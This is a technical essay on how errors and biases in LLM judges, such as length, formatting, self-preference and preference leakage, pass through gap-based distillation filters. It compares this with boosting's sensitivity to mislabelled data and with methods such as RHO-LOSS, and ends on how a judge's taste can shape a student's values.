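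The ratio gets much worse as the student improves. When the student has nearly caught up, τ is 0.5, and each point of real improvement comes with 3 standard deviations of tilt. With random error present and a threshold of 3, the tilt is 0.87 and the average true gap is only 0.5.

The formula assumes that L is unrelated to quality. But longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more of what the user needs, and then some of the extra length in the kept set is justified.

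### How much of the error repeats

Random error is substantial when two answers are close. In Yagubyan's study of two small judges, which made 50 comparisons per question, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on the question. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate exceeded 20% on more than a quarter of the questions. On average, eleven calls were enough to recover the 50-call majority with 95% probability. But the two judges disagreed on 24% of the questions, and calling either of them more often would not settle those disagreements.

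In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector work, one judge scored the same answer ten times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05, depending on the quality measured. Across three judges, the standard deviation was 0.10 to 0.22, two to four times as large. *MÖVE* concludes that the disagreement between judges is systematic.

That conclusion needs qualifying for a gap filter. Some of the disagreement arises because some judges score more generously than others. Average faithfulness scores were 0.90 from one judge and 0.82 from another, and a difference like that cancels out of the gap. Some of the disagreement may also come from repeated misreadings, which count as random error. But a bias that all three judges share would not show up as disagreement.

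*CyclicJudge* (2026) derives what extra measurement can do about differences between judges. When K judges from a panel of N score a benchmark, the variance of the average score includes the term

(σ_J² / K) × (N − K) / (N − 1)

where σ_J² is the variance of the judges' individual biases. More questions or more answers per question leave this term unchanged. Using three judges from a panel of nine cuts it to a quarter of its value for one judge. Using all nine makes it zero, but only because the formula measures each bias relative to the panel's average.

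Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how stable judges' verdicts are for pairs of answers that are close or far apart in quality. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones, while GPT-5-Chat did so on 14% and 44%.

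This supports the claim that verdicts are more reliable when answers really differ, and suggests that a judge becomes less reliable as the student approaches the teacher. But the measure combines random error with position bias, and the 2023 and 2024 gap filters should have removed most of the position bias by averaging over both answer orders. Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from the judge changing its standards between pairs, since inconsistency fell by 16% when the judge wrote its criteria once per question and used them for every pair.

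### What judges overrate

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench to measure twelve biases. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. For style biases, a language model rewrote the better answer to remove a feature, such as confident wording, and rewrote the worse answer to add it. A second model checked that the better answer was still better. For other biases, they changed the order of the answers, the surrounding prompt or the author's stated identity.

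The next table shows how often a verdict that had been right became wrong after the change. The last column is calculated from their counts and gives the net fall in accuracy, after subtracting the verdicts that changed from wrong to right:

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Agreeing with the user | Position | All biases | Net fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 41% | 40% | 53% | 35% | 21.5 |
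| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 22% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 18% | 9% | 8% | 12% | 4.9 |
| o4-mini | 31% | 14% | 15% | 9% | 12% | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 12% | 12% | 25% | 12% | 2.2 |

Lion used GPT-3.5 as its referee, and the result for length makes it likely that the early gap filters were considerably biased towards long answers. The later judges did much better, although o4-mini still failed nearly a third of the length tests.

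The net figures suggest that part of the apparent bias in the stronger judges is noise. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 verdicts changed from right to wrong, but 291 changed from wrong to right. A judge with no bias would also change some verdicts in both directions. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts changed from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, an imbalance that noise can't explain.

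However, the net figures are probably too low. The checking step kept only rewritten pairs that a strong model still ranked correctly, so it favoured pairs that the rewriting had made easier. The true effect on Claude probably lies between the two figures. All these rates come from pairs in which the researchers set a feature against quality, and such pairs will be rarer in an ordinary pool.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a judge's bias. Two of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested were each 83% accurate on unaltered pairs, but after the changes one lost 11% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23%. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) similarly found that three of the four judges it compared favoured longer answers and the fourth did not, a difference that a single figure for agreement with people could hide.

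To estimate β, a developer needs to know how much a feature shifts the judge's score. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10 before and after changes that did not alter their content. Cues meant to lower the score, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, lowered it by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Cues meant to raise the score raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points on average, even with two favourable cues that had lowered scores left out of the average.

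B can be large even when the judge's bonuses are small, because a penalty on the student's answer widens the gap as much as an equal bonus on the teacher's. A student with an unpolished style could therefore produce wide gaps even if the judge gave the teacher no bonus.

Many of these cues are also unlike anything in a normal answer. Length is the most relevant cue. Adding a few phrases raised the scores of Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.16 points, averaged over nine question sets. If β were 0.2 instead of 0.75, the tilt in the worked case would be only 0.14. But one line and four paragraphs differ by much more than a few phrases, so β could be well above 0.2 for a teacher that writes at length.

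Errors can also come from the judge's instructions. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave Llama-3.1-8B four worked examples of verdicts before asking it to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They held the answers fixed and changed the balance of the examples:

| Examples shown to the judge | Accepted, first dataset | Accepted, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
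| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (two sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Mostly positive examples made the judge far too lenient, but mostly negative ones didn't make it too strict. Only one set of examples was mostly positive, and it also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Results from tests with a single example differed in the same direction, but by less (5 and 7 points).

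Repeating the call with the same prompt would not remove this error, though much of the leniency might cancel out when the gap is computed. Examples in which the longer answer always wins would be a greater danger for a gap filter. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test this, but a judge influenced by the balance of its examples might also learn from them to favor longer answers.

Formatting bias is the bias best shown to persist in strong judges. It affected every judge in the first table and most of those in Soumik's study. Length bias now varies by judge. Position still affects judgments of close pairs, but developers can largely cancel this effect. Most of the strong judges in these tests date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for models in use at the end of 2026.

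### When the judge is related to the teacher

When one model is both teacher and judge, as in Lion, TAPIR and CodecLM, any bias it has toward its own writing adds to every judged gap.

This *self-preference* is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve their high scores. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines it as how much more likely a judge is to choose an inferior answer when the answer is its own than when a similarly inferior one comes from another model. The comparison also accounts for hard questions, on which a judge may choose wrongly without favouring any model.

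Recent results conflict. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), before controls, GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher than other models' answers and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared under controls.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges' preference for their own answers persisted on medical questions. It compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave the same answer, which keeps quality fixed. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, including judges whose answers rarely came first. Removing the scoring criteria didn't weaken the effect, and revealing who had written each answer changed it by only about 8%. Answers from the judge's wider model family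 gained about as much as its own.

The method may exaggerate self-preference, because outside judges that also favor their own answers would rank other models' answers lower. But this would itself require self-preference in the outside judges, so it can't explain away the whole result. A developer who uses the same model as teacher and judge should expect it to favor its own answers somewhat, though the bias may not be large or the same for every model.

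The bonus's effect on the kept set depends on whether it varies from answer to answer. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 points to every teacher answer. A threshold of 3 then works like a threshold of 2.5 with a fair judge. In the worked case without a length bias, the filter would keep 24% of the pool instead of 17%, and the average true gap would fall from 2.6 to 2.4. The kept set would not tilt towards any feature. If the developers instead ranked the examples and kept the top 5,000, they would keep the same examples with or without the bonus.

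In CodecLM, a constant bonus for the teacher would even help somewhat, because the judge's verdicts in favor of the student are less reliable than those in favor of the teacher. With the bonus, the student's answer would need to be 3.5 points better by the judge's other standards to enter the training set.

A bonus that varies with style is a case of βL, where L is how typical an answer is of the teacher's writing. It tilts the kept set towards the most typical answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that connects self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. If judges reward text they find predictable, the bonus will vary between answers, and part of it will tilt the kept set.

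The preference can also pass to models trained on the teacher's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned students on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the same three models judge the students against each other. *Preference leakage* occurs when a judge favours a student because the student learned from the judge or from a related model.

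The leakage score compares the win rates that two judges gave the same student. If a student won 60% of its comparisons when its own teacher judged and 40% when the other teacher did, its average win rate would be 50%. The 60% from its own teacher is 20% above that average, so the student would score 20%. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' scores.

For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, but about zero with GPT-4o and Llama. So leakage is common without being universal. Using a different judge from the teacher's family reduced it, as the following scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini students show:

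| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage was much weaker after DPO (5.2%), where the teacher model supplied only verdicts, not answers for the student to copy. Style seems to account for much of the leakage. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking them to do so would not reveal the problem.

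In a training loop, leakage could make the judged gaps shrink too fast. At first, the judge gives only the teacher's answers extra credit for their style. As the student copies that style, its answers get the extra credit too, and the gap narrows even where the student is no more accurate. The developers might conclude that the student had caught up. Li and colleagues didn't study such a loop, but leakage would produce the pattern seen in Lion's student, which nearly matched ChatGPT when GPT-4 was the judge but not on exams.

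Choosing a judge from another family does not always solve the problem, because many judges were trained on a popular teacher's outputs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Mistral-7B as a judge on verdicts from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They tested both versions on pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written a worse answer that looked good. The GPT-4-trained judge picked the better answer 18% of the time, and the GPT-3.5-trained one 27%. Both figures are low because the test is meant to fool judges. But the GPT-4-trained judge was slightly more accurate on ordinary comparisons, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain its lower score.

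### How often judges are badly wrong

For the student that had nearly caught up with the teacher, gross judging errors on 2% of prompts made the widest judged gaps the least trustworthy, so it matters how often real judges make such errors.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, measured how badly two reward models were wrong when they ranked a pair of answers incorrectly. Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B and learned from the same human comparisons. One learned only which answer people preferred, and the other also learned how strong the preference was. The table shows their errors on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models:

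| | Direction only | Direction and strength |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 433 | 282 |
| Average margin when wrong | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest margin when wrong | about 20 | about 2.5 |

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the second model makes fewer mistakes and is much less confident when it makes them. The drop in mistakes is clear, but the drop in confidence is harder to interpret because reward models don't share a scale. The second model's training method also restrains the size of its scores, which would shrink its margins whether it was right or wrong. In both models, the largest error was about five times the average error, as one would expect if the models' errors differed mainly in scale.

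Reward models can score on very different scales. In results from Zhou and colleagues, two models with 83% accuracy had average margins of 9.15 and 1.44, so a margin of 3 would be modest for the first and very wide for the second. To tell whether an error is gross, a developer has to compare its margin with that model's usual margins, but Afsharrad and colleagues don't report the margins of correct verdicts.

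Their results still show that a reward model can be wrong by several times its typical error. They don't show how often a prompted judge with a ten-point scale is wrong by 3 points or more, which a developer would need to know for the filters described here. The 2% in the earlier calculation is therefore still an assumption, and small changes to it greatly change the result when few real gaps are left.

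Some gross errors may come from ordinary biases acting on unusual answers. With β = 0.75, a teacher's answer gains 3.75 undeserved points, nearly as much as in the Everest example, if its lead in length over the student's is 5 standard deviations above average. If length differences followed a normal distribution, this would happen about once in 3.5 million prompts. Such extremes can be much more common in real data, because one model sometimes writes a page where another writes a line. For those pairs, a very wide gap in scores may reflect little more than length, and scoring them again would give much the same result.

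## What boosting shows about hard examples with wrong labels

Selecting for wide judged gaps repeatedly trains the student on prompts where it appears to fail, and some of those apparent failures are the judge's mistakes. Machine-learning researchers met a similar problem in the 1990s with *boosting*, a technique that trains many simple classifiers in sequence, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. Those examples included mislabeled ones as well as hard ones.

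### One round of AdaBoost

AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1996, is the best-known boosting algorithm. Suppose it has ten examples to sort into two classes, and each starts with a weight of 0.1. A round has three steps:

1. AdaBoost trains a simple classifier on the weighted examples and adds up the weight of those it gets wrong. This sum is the weighted error, ε. If the classifier misses three examples, ε = 0.3.
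2. The classifier gets a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) in the final decision, here 0.42. A classifier no better than a coin toss (ε = 0.5) gets no vote.
3. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each missed example by e^α (1.53) and of every other example by e^−α (0.65), then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

The three missed examples now weigh 0.167 each and the other seven 0.071, so the missed examples' combined share of the weight has risen from 30% to 50%. The formula for α brings that share to 50% for any ε, so a next classifier that repeated the last one would do no better than chance on the new weights.

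In one round, the weight of a misclassified example grows by a factor of (1 − ε)/ε relative to that of a correctly classified one. This factor is 2.33 when ε = 0.3. If ε stays at 0.3, an example that every classifier gets wrong weighs 69 times as much after five rounds as one that every classifier gets right, and nearly 4,800 times as much after ten. The growth slows if ε rises towards 0.5.

This is a sensible way to learn difficult cases. But if an easy example has the wrong label, every good classifier will disagree with that label, and AdaBoost will give the example more and more weight.

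### Dietterich's experiments with wrong labels

In *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, Dietterich (2000) measured the damage by comparing three methods that combine many decision trees built by a program called C4.5. AdaBoost used up to 100 trees. *Bagging* used 200, each trained on a random sample drawn with replacement. *Randomization* trained 200 trees on the full data, choosing at random among the 20 best splits at each branch.

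On 33 public datasets with no added noise, AdaBoost did best. It was significantly better than bagging on eight and worse on one, and better than randomization on seven and worse on one. Dietterich then took nine datasets on which the methods had differed and changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels to wrong ones. The table shows AdaBoost's wins, losses and ties:

| Wrong labels added | Against a single tree | Against bagging | Against randomization |
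|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 |

Mislabeling 5% of the examples was enough to make AdaBoost do worse than bagging, reversing their original order. With 20% mislabeled, AdaBoost usually did worse than a single tree. Dietterich warns that the significance test gives too many false positives, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent reversal.

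Bagging still beat a single tree on seven of the nine datasets at the highest noise level. It trains each tree on a random sample that leaves out about 37% of the examples, so any given wrong label is missing from the training data of many trees. Dietterich says this probably explains the result, but didn't test it.

He did check the explanation for AdaBoost's failure. In one dataset, 560 of 2,800 examples had corrupted labels. Their share of the weight rose quickly from 20% to 50%, so the average corrupted example weighed four times as much as the average clean one. AdaBoost always gives half the weight to the examples the last tree missed, so a 50% share is expected if each new tree missed mainly the corrupted examples. The later trees were wrong about 45% of the time, so they did little better than guessing.

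### A dataset that defeats many boosters

AdaBoost's steep weighting seems to be the obvious reason that wrong labels harm it. An example's *margin*, m, is the total vote for its label minus the total vote against it, so a negative margin means that the combined classifier gets the example wrong. AdaBoost minimises the sum of e^−m over all examples and weights each example in proportion to e^−m, which has no upper limit. A later algorithm, LogitBoost, minimises the sum of ln(1 + e^−m) instead. Its weights are 1/(1 + e^m), which stay below 1, so even a badly misclassified example gets less than twice the weight of one with a margin of zero.

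Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that gentler weights of this kind are not enough. Both sums use a *convex* function of the margin, one whose slope never decreases. For any such function that satisfies some mild conditions, and any noise rate above zero and below one half, they construct a dataset that the booster can classify perfectly with clean labels, but on which it gets half the examples wrong when labels are flipped at random at that rate. Neither stopping the algorithm early nor limiting the total size of the votes to an amount fixed beforehand prevents the failure.

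The dataset has only four examples, all with the correct label +1. Each has two features, and γ is a small positive number:

| Example | Copies | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Puller | 1 | γ | 5γ |
| Penalizer | 2 | γ | −γ |

The booster picks two numbers, α₁ and α₂, multiplies each feature by its number and predicts the sign of the sum. The first feature alone, with a positive α₁, gives the right answer for all four examples.

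If 10% of the labels are flipped, a large α₁ produces a very large loss on each flipped copy of the large-margin example, so the booster keeps α₁ modest. But the other examples then have scores close to zero, which also adds to the loss. The booster can reduce this loss by raising α₂, which increases the puller's score by five times as much as it lowers each penalizer's. If γ is small enough, α₂ ends up larger than α₁ and both penalizers' scores have the wrong sign.

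For example, with γ = 0.05, AdaBoost's sum is lowest at about α₁ = 1.27 and α₂ = 2.01. The large-margin example then scores 1.27, the puller 0.57 and each penalizer −0.04, so the booster misclassifies both penalizers even though their labels were mostly correct. The flipped labels that did the most harm were on the large-margin example, which is the easiest.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, accept the result but attribute it to the type of model, a single weighted sum of features. In an earlier version, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), they extended the negative result to a broader class of losses. They then used one boosting algorithm to train three types of model on the same data. The weighted sums were no more accurate than a coin toss when γ was small, while decision trees and nearest-neighbour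 classifiers were unaffected by the noise. This dataset is trivial for a tree, which can predict "positive" everywhere without branching because most of the labels are positive.

Their reply shows that a convex loss does not make every model fail. But their analysis assumes that the model sees every possible example, with right and wrong labels in their true proportions, so the right labels can outweigh the wrong ones. Real datasets usually have one label per example, and a flexible model can memorise a wrong one. AdaBoost did badly with Dietterich's classifiers even though they were trees. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model, which is much more flexible than a sum of two features, but a language model could still memorise wrong labels.

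### Limiting the weight of one example

Some boosting algorithms stop focusing on very hard examples. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) describes how an earlier algorithm, Boost-by-Majority, "gives up" on examples that are far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. It gives them less weight in later rounds because it is unlikely to classify them correctly by the end. BrownBoost is a version of Boost-by-Majority that adapts to the accuracy of each classifier. Its user chooses in advance what share of the examples it may misclassify, and if that share is zero, BrownBoost becomes AdaBoost.

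Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, compared the two on a larger dataset modelled on Long and Servedio's. These are error rates measured against the true labels:

| Labels flipped | AdaBoost | BrownBoost | AdaBoost, wider margins | BrownBoost, wider margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 3% | 6% | 2% |
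| 30% | 24% | 9% | 12% | 4% |

BrownBoost did better throughout, but AdaBoost's losses were much smaller when the classes were easier to separate. BrownBoost also needs a good estimate of the noise rate. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, its error on the clean labels was 34% when it was allowed to give up on 18% of the examples, and zero when it was allowed to give up on 22%.

*Smooth boosting* puts a fixed cap on the weight of each example. Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, gives the example of a classifier that can tolerate 10% bad examples, trained on m examples of which 1% are bad. If no example weighs more than 10/m, the bad ones hold at most 10% of the total weight. With a cap of 20/m, they could hold 20%, and training might fail. The cap in Servedio's algorithm is 1/(κm), where κ is the error rate the user will accept, so asking for a more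 accurate classifier raises the cap.

Capping the weights limits the damage but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Long and Servedio tested MadaBoost, which also caps its weights, on data with 10% of labels flipped. Its training error was 27%, compared with 33% for AdaBoost. A simple majority vote of the features would have been wrong only on the flipped labels.

### A threshold as a capped booster

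Like boosting, a gap filter favours cases where the learner seems to fail, but its weights are more like Servedio's than AdaBoost's. If it keeps a share k of m examples, each kept example has a weight of 1/(km) and the rest have none. Keeping a tenth of the pool therefore gives each kept example a weight of 10/m, which is the cap in Servedio's example.

The cap is also calculated the same way here. If a share η of the pool is bad and the filter keeps a share k of the pool, bad examples can make up at most η/k of the kept set. In the earlier illustration, gross errors in the teacher's favour affected 1% of the prompts and the filter kept 5.9% of all prompts, so their 17% share of the kept set was the maximum possible.

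Ordinary judge error behaves quite differently from a flipped label. In the worked case of a student well behind its teacher, a threshold of 3 cut the share of examples where the teacher's answer was worse than the student's from 25% to 1%. AdaBoost would have given the bad examples more weight, because flipping the label of an easy example makes it look like the learner's worst failure. A judged gap has a size, unlike a class label, so a wide gap can be evidence that the teacher's answer really is better.

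Large errors don't have this protection. Suppose the student's answer is 6 points better, but the judge mixes up the two answers. The judged gap is then 6 points in the teacher's favour, so the prompt passes easily, much like the flipped copy of the large-margin example. Boosting is therefore a poor guide to the effect of small random errors, but a better guide to the effect of rare, large ones. We can learn less from it about a judge's consistent biases, because most of these experiments flipped labels at random.

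The DPO loss, −log σ(z), equals ln(1 + e^−z), the function that LogitBoost minimises, with the student's preference for the chosen answer, z, as the margin. DPO therefore has the same cap as LogitBoost, so a pair that the student keeps ordering against its label gets at most twice the weight of a pair on which z is zero.

Even so, a few mislabelled pairs can get much of the weight. Suppose that 2 of 100 pairs have reversed labels, and the student has reached a margin of +3 on the 98 correct pairs and −3 on the other two. The two reversed pairs then have 29% of the total weight under DPO, compared with 89% under AdaBoost's weighting. The student might eventually memorise the two bad labels, and their weight would then fall, but the student would already have learned the errors. So even if the filter runs only once, DPO can still concentrate some weight on bad labels.

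### When the filter runs again

The judge's errors can compound only if a loop re-scores the student and filters again. Suppose the filter keeps 1,000 prompts, and the judge misjudges the same 20 of them every time. In each round, the student closes the gap on half of the other remaining prompts, and the filter drops them. The 20 mistakes are 2% of the kept set at first, 4% after one round and 40% after five. The ratio of mistakes to real gaps doubles each round, which is close to AdaBoost's factor of 2.33. Adding new prompts each round would dilute the mistakes.

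This calculation assumes that the misjudged gaps persist, and many would not. A gap due to luck will probably shrink when the judge scores the answers again. A gap due to length closes once the student learns to write longer answers. The prompt then leaves the kept set, but the student has already learned the judge's bias toward length. The mistakes most likely to build up are those that the judge repeats and the student doesn't learn, perhaps because the teacher's answer is false and conflicts with the rest of the data.

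Examples are also no longer weighted equally if the loop adds new examples to the old ones. Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2LLM*, built such a loop for tasks with very little data. The student, Llama-2-7B, trained on a small set of labelled "seed" examples and then answered the same questions. For each one it got wrong, the teacher, GPT-3.5, wrote a similar example. The researchers added these to the training set and retrained the student from scratch, for ten rounds.

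Starting from 100 school mathematics problems, the student reached 23.7% on the GSM8K test when the teacher wrote new examples based on the student's current failures. It reached 16.3% when the teacher wrote about the same number of new examples in one batch, so following the failures helped in this case. But the loop identified failures by comparing answers with the seed labels, not by asking a judge, and the researchers didn't test the effect of errors in those labels.

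They did limit compounding by generating new examples only from the seeds. A seed that the student always misses gains one new example per round, so it has ten descendants after ten rounds. If the teacher also imitated its own earlier examples and the student kept missing all of them, the seed and its descendants would double in number every round and reach 1,024 after ten, which is close to AdaBoost's growth.

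The researchers chose the first rule partly because some of the teacher's examples contained logical errors, which further copying could spread. When they tried the second rule, the teacher wrote 4,302 new examples instead of 471, and accuracy fell from 23.75% to 18.32%. On CaseHOLD, a set of legal questions, accuracy fell by only 0.75 points. The spread of errors may explain the decline, but the researchers also suggest that the new examples drifted away from the original data, and the test doesn't separate these two explanations.

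In a loop based on judged gaps, even the first generation of examples may come from a mistake by the judge. Lion also modelled new prompts on ones it had generated earlier, although its fixed quota per round kept the number of new prompts from growing exponentially. Whether or not the loop compounds such mistakes, it differs from boosting because the teacher may still answer well on a prompt that the judge misjudged.

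### Separating hard examples from mislabelled ones

Neural networks have the same problem with hard examples as AdaBoost. A common way to speed up training is to pick the examples with the highest *loss*, those whose labels the model gives the lowest probability. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) reports controlled experiments in which this rule overwhelmingly picked examples with corrupted labels, making the trained models much worse.

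The opposite rule is to train on the examples with the lowest loss. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses this rule because neural networks first learn patterns that many examples share and only later memorise the labels that don't fit. A high loss early in training is therefore a sign of a wrong label. The method starts with all the data and drops a growing share of high-loss examples until, after ten passes, that share equals the estimated share of wrong labels.

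It trains two networks at once, and each picks the low-loss examples that the other will learn from. If a network chose its own examples, a mistaken choice would make it more confident in the same mistake. Two networks that start from different random values make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits. The single network also selects low-loss examples:

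| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | One network | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all digits | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| 50%, spread over all digits | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| 45%, similar digits confused | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |

The last row most resembles a judge's systematic error. All three methods did worse there than in the row above, even though fewer labels were wrong, because models more easily learn consistent mistakes as if they were a pattern. The second network also helped most in that row.

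But Co-teaching drops hard examples along with mislabelled ones, because both have a high loss early in training. The equivalent for a gap filter would be to prefer teacher answers to which the student already assigns a high probability. That would exclude many of the examples where the student has room to improve, which are the ones the filter is meant to find.

Mindermann and colleagues do try to separate the two. They first train a small second model on other data from the same source, then score each example by

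loss under the current model − loss under the second model

They call this the *reducible holdout loss*, and their method RHO-LOSS. The second term estimates the loss that would remain even after learning from good data. A hard example with a correct label should be fairly predictable to a model that has studied similar cases, whereas a randomly wrong label should surprise any model. With invented numbers:

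| Example | Current model's loss | Second model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hard, correct label | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong label | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

A rule based on high loss doesn't separate the last two examples, while RHO-LOSS ranks the hard one clearly higher. On Clothing-1M, a million clothing images with unreliable labels from the web, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection and ended with 2% higher accuracy, even though the second model was only 62% accurate.

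The method reduces the number of training steps more than it reduces computation. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists the extra computation needed to train the second model, run it over the whole dataset, and compute the current model's loss on every candidate in each batch. Developers can reuse the results of the first two across many training runs but must repeat the third in every run. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) adapts the method to language models.

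RHO-LOSS also selects by a gap between two models, but both models predict the same label. Developers with preference pairs could do something similar by training a second model on a separate set of judged pairs and dropping pairs whose labels that model gives a low probability. This should catch many accidentally reversed labels. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that the reward model's labels were less reliable on pairs where the student strongly disagreed with them.

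RHO-LOSS would not filter out errors caused by a consistent bias. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, the second model will learn that preference from the separate pairs too. Its loss will be low on a pair where the judge wrongly chose the longer answer, while a student that still favors the shorter answer will have a high loss. RHO-LOSS would then rank the pair as hard, learnable and worth training on. To catch the error, the second model would have to learn from labels without the judge's bias.

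## How much of the judge's error reaches the model's values

A program can easily label arithmetic answers without the judge's bias, but no program can check whether an assistant should have added a moral reminder to its answer. The student can therefore learn a judge's bias toward such reminders from the filtered data without any test detecting it.

### Why values are more exposed than arithmetic

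Suppose a user wants help wording a message to cancel dinner with a friend. The student writes a decent message. The teacher writes a slightly better one and adds two sentences on why honesty matters in friendships, and the judge gives an extra point for those sentences. That point is an error only if the developers would have preferred the message alone, and they may never have thought about it. Arithmetic has a standard before the judge scores anything, but for advice, the judge's preferences settle whatever the developers left undecided. The developers can't measure the judge's error until they decide what they want.

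In some cases, asking people shows whether a judge's preference is an error. Soumik showed two annotators 30 pairs that differed only in formatting. The annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. With moralising, though, the annotators' answers would depend on their own values.

A wrong verdict on a sum also concerns only that sum, while a judge's taste applies to thousands of prompts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured how far each sort of error spreads in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They trained students with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know", and a judge decided which answers to reward.

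A judge's errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

A judge's doubts about a whole category can spread to questions outside the training set. One judge was slightly unsure about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve questions of this kind among the 750 used for training, but the judge, at its strictest setting, rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama was tested on former-state capitals that had not appeared in the training questions, and it refused to name 98% of those it could name before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had made it less willing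 to answer but left its knowledge almost intact.

A judge's preference for moral reminders applies to a kind of answer, so it should behave more like the doubt about former states than like a single wrong verdict. But Yue and Vance tested the effect only on short factual questions. They also tried a task about refusing requests, but couldn't test the effect there because the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories.

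### The share of a trait in the kept set

A small calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that 10% of the teacher's answers moralise, that the student's never do, and that moralising has nothing to do with quality. The judge overrates it by one point. For all other answers, the judged gaps are those of the student well behind its teacher, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.12. At a threshold of 3, the pass rates are

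plain answers: 1 − Φ((3 − 1) / 2.12) = 17%

moralising answers: 1 − Φ((3 − 2) / 2.12) = 32%

and the share of moralising answers in the kept set is

(0.10 × 0.32) / (0.10 × 0.32 + 0.90 × 0.17) = 17%

For the student that has nearly caught up, the judged gaps have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.58. Only 4% of plain answers pass, compared with 13% of moralising ones, and moralising answers make up 27% of those that pass. The threshold is further out in the tail for this student, so one extra point more than triples an answer's chance of passing.

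The result depends on the size of the bonus and on the threshold:

| Threshold and bonus | Student well behind | Student nearly caught up |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1, bonus 1 | 13% | 17% |
| Threshold 3, bonus 1 | 17% | 27% |
| Threshold 5, bonus 1 | 23% | 43% |
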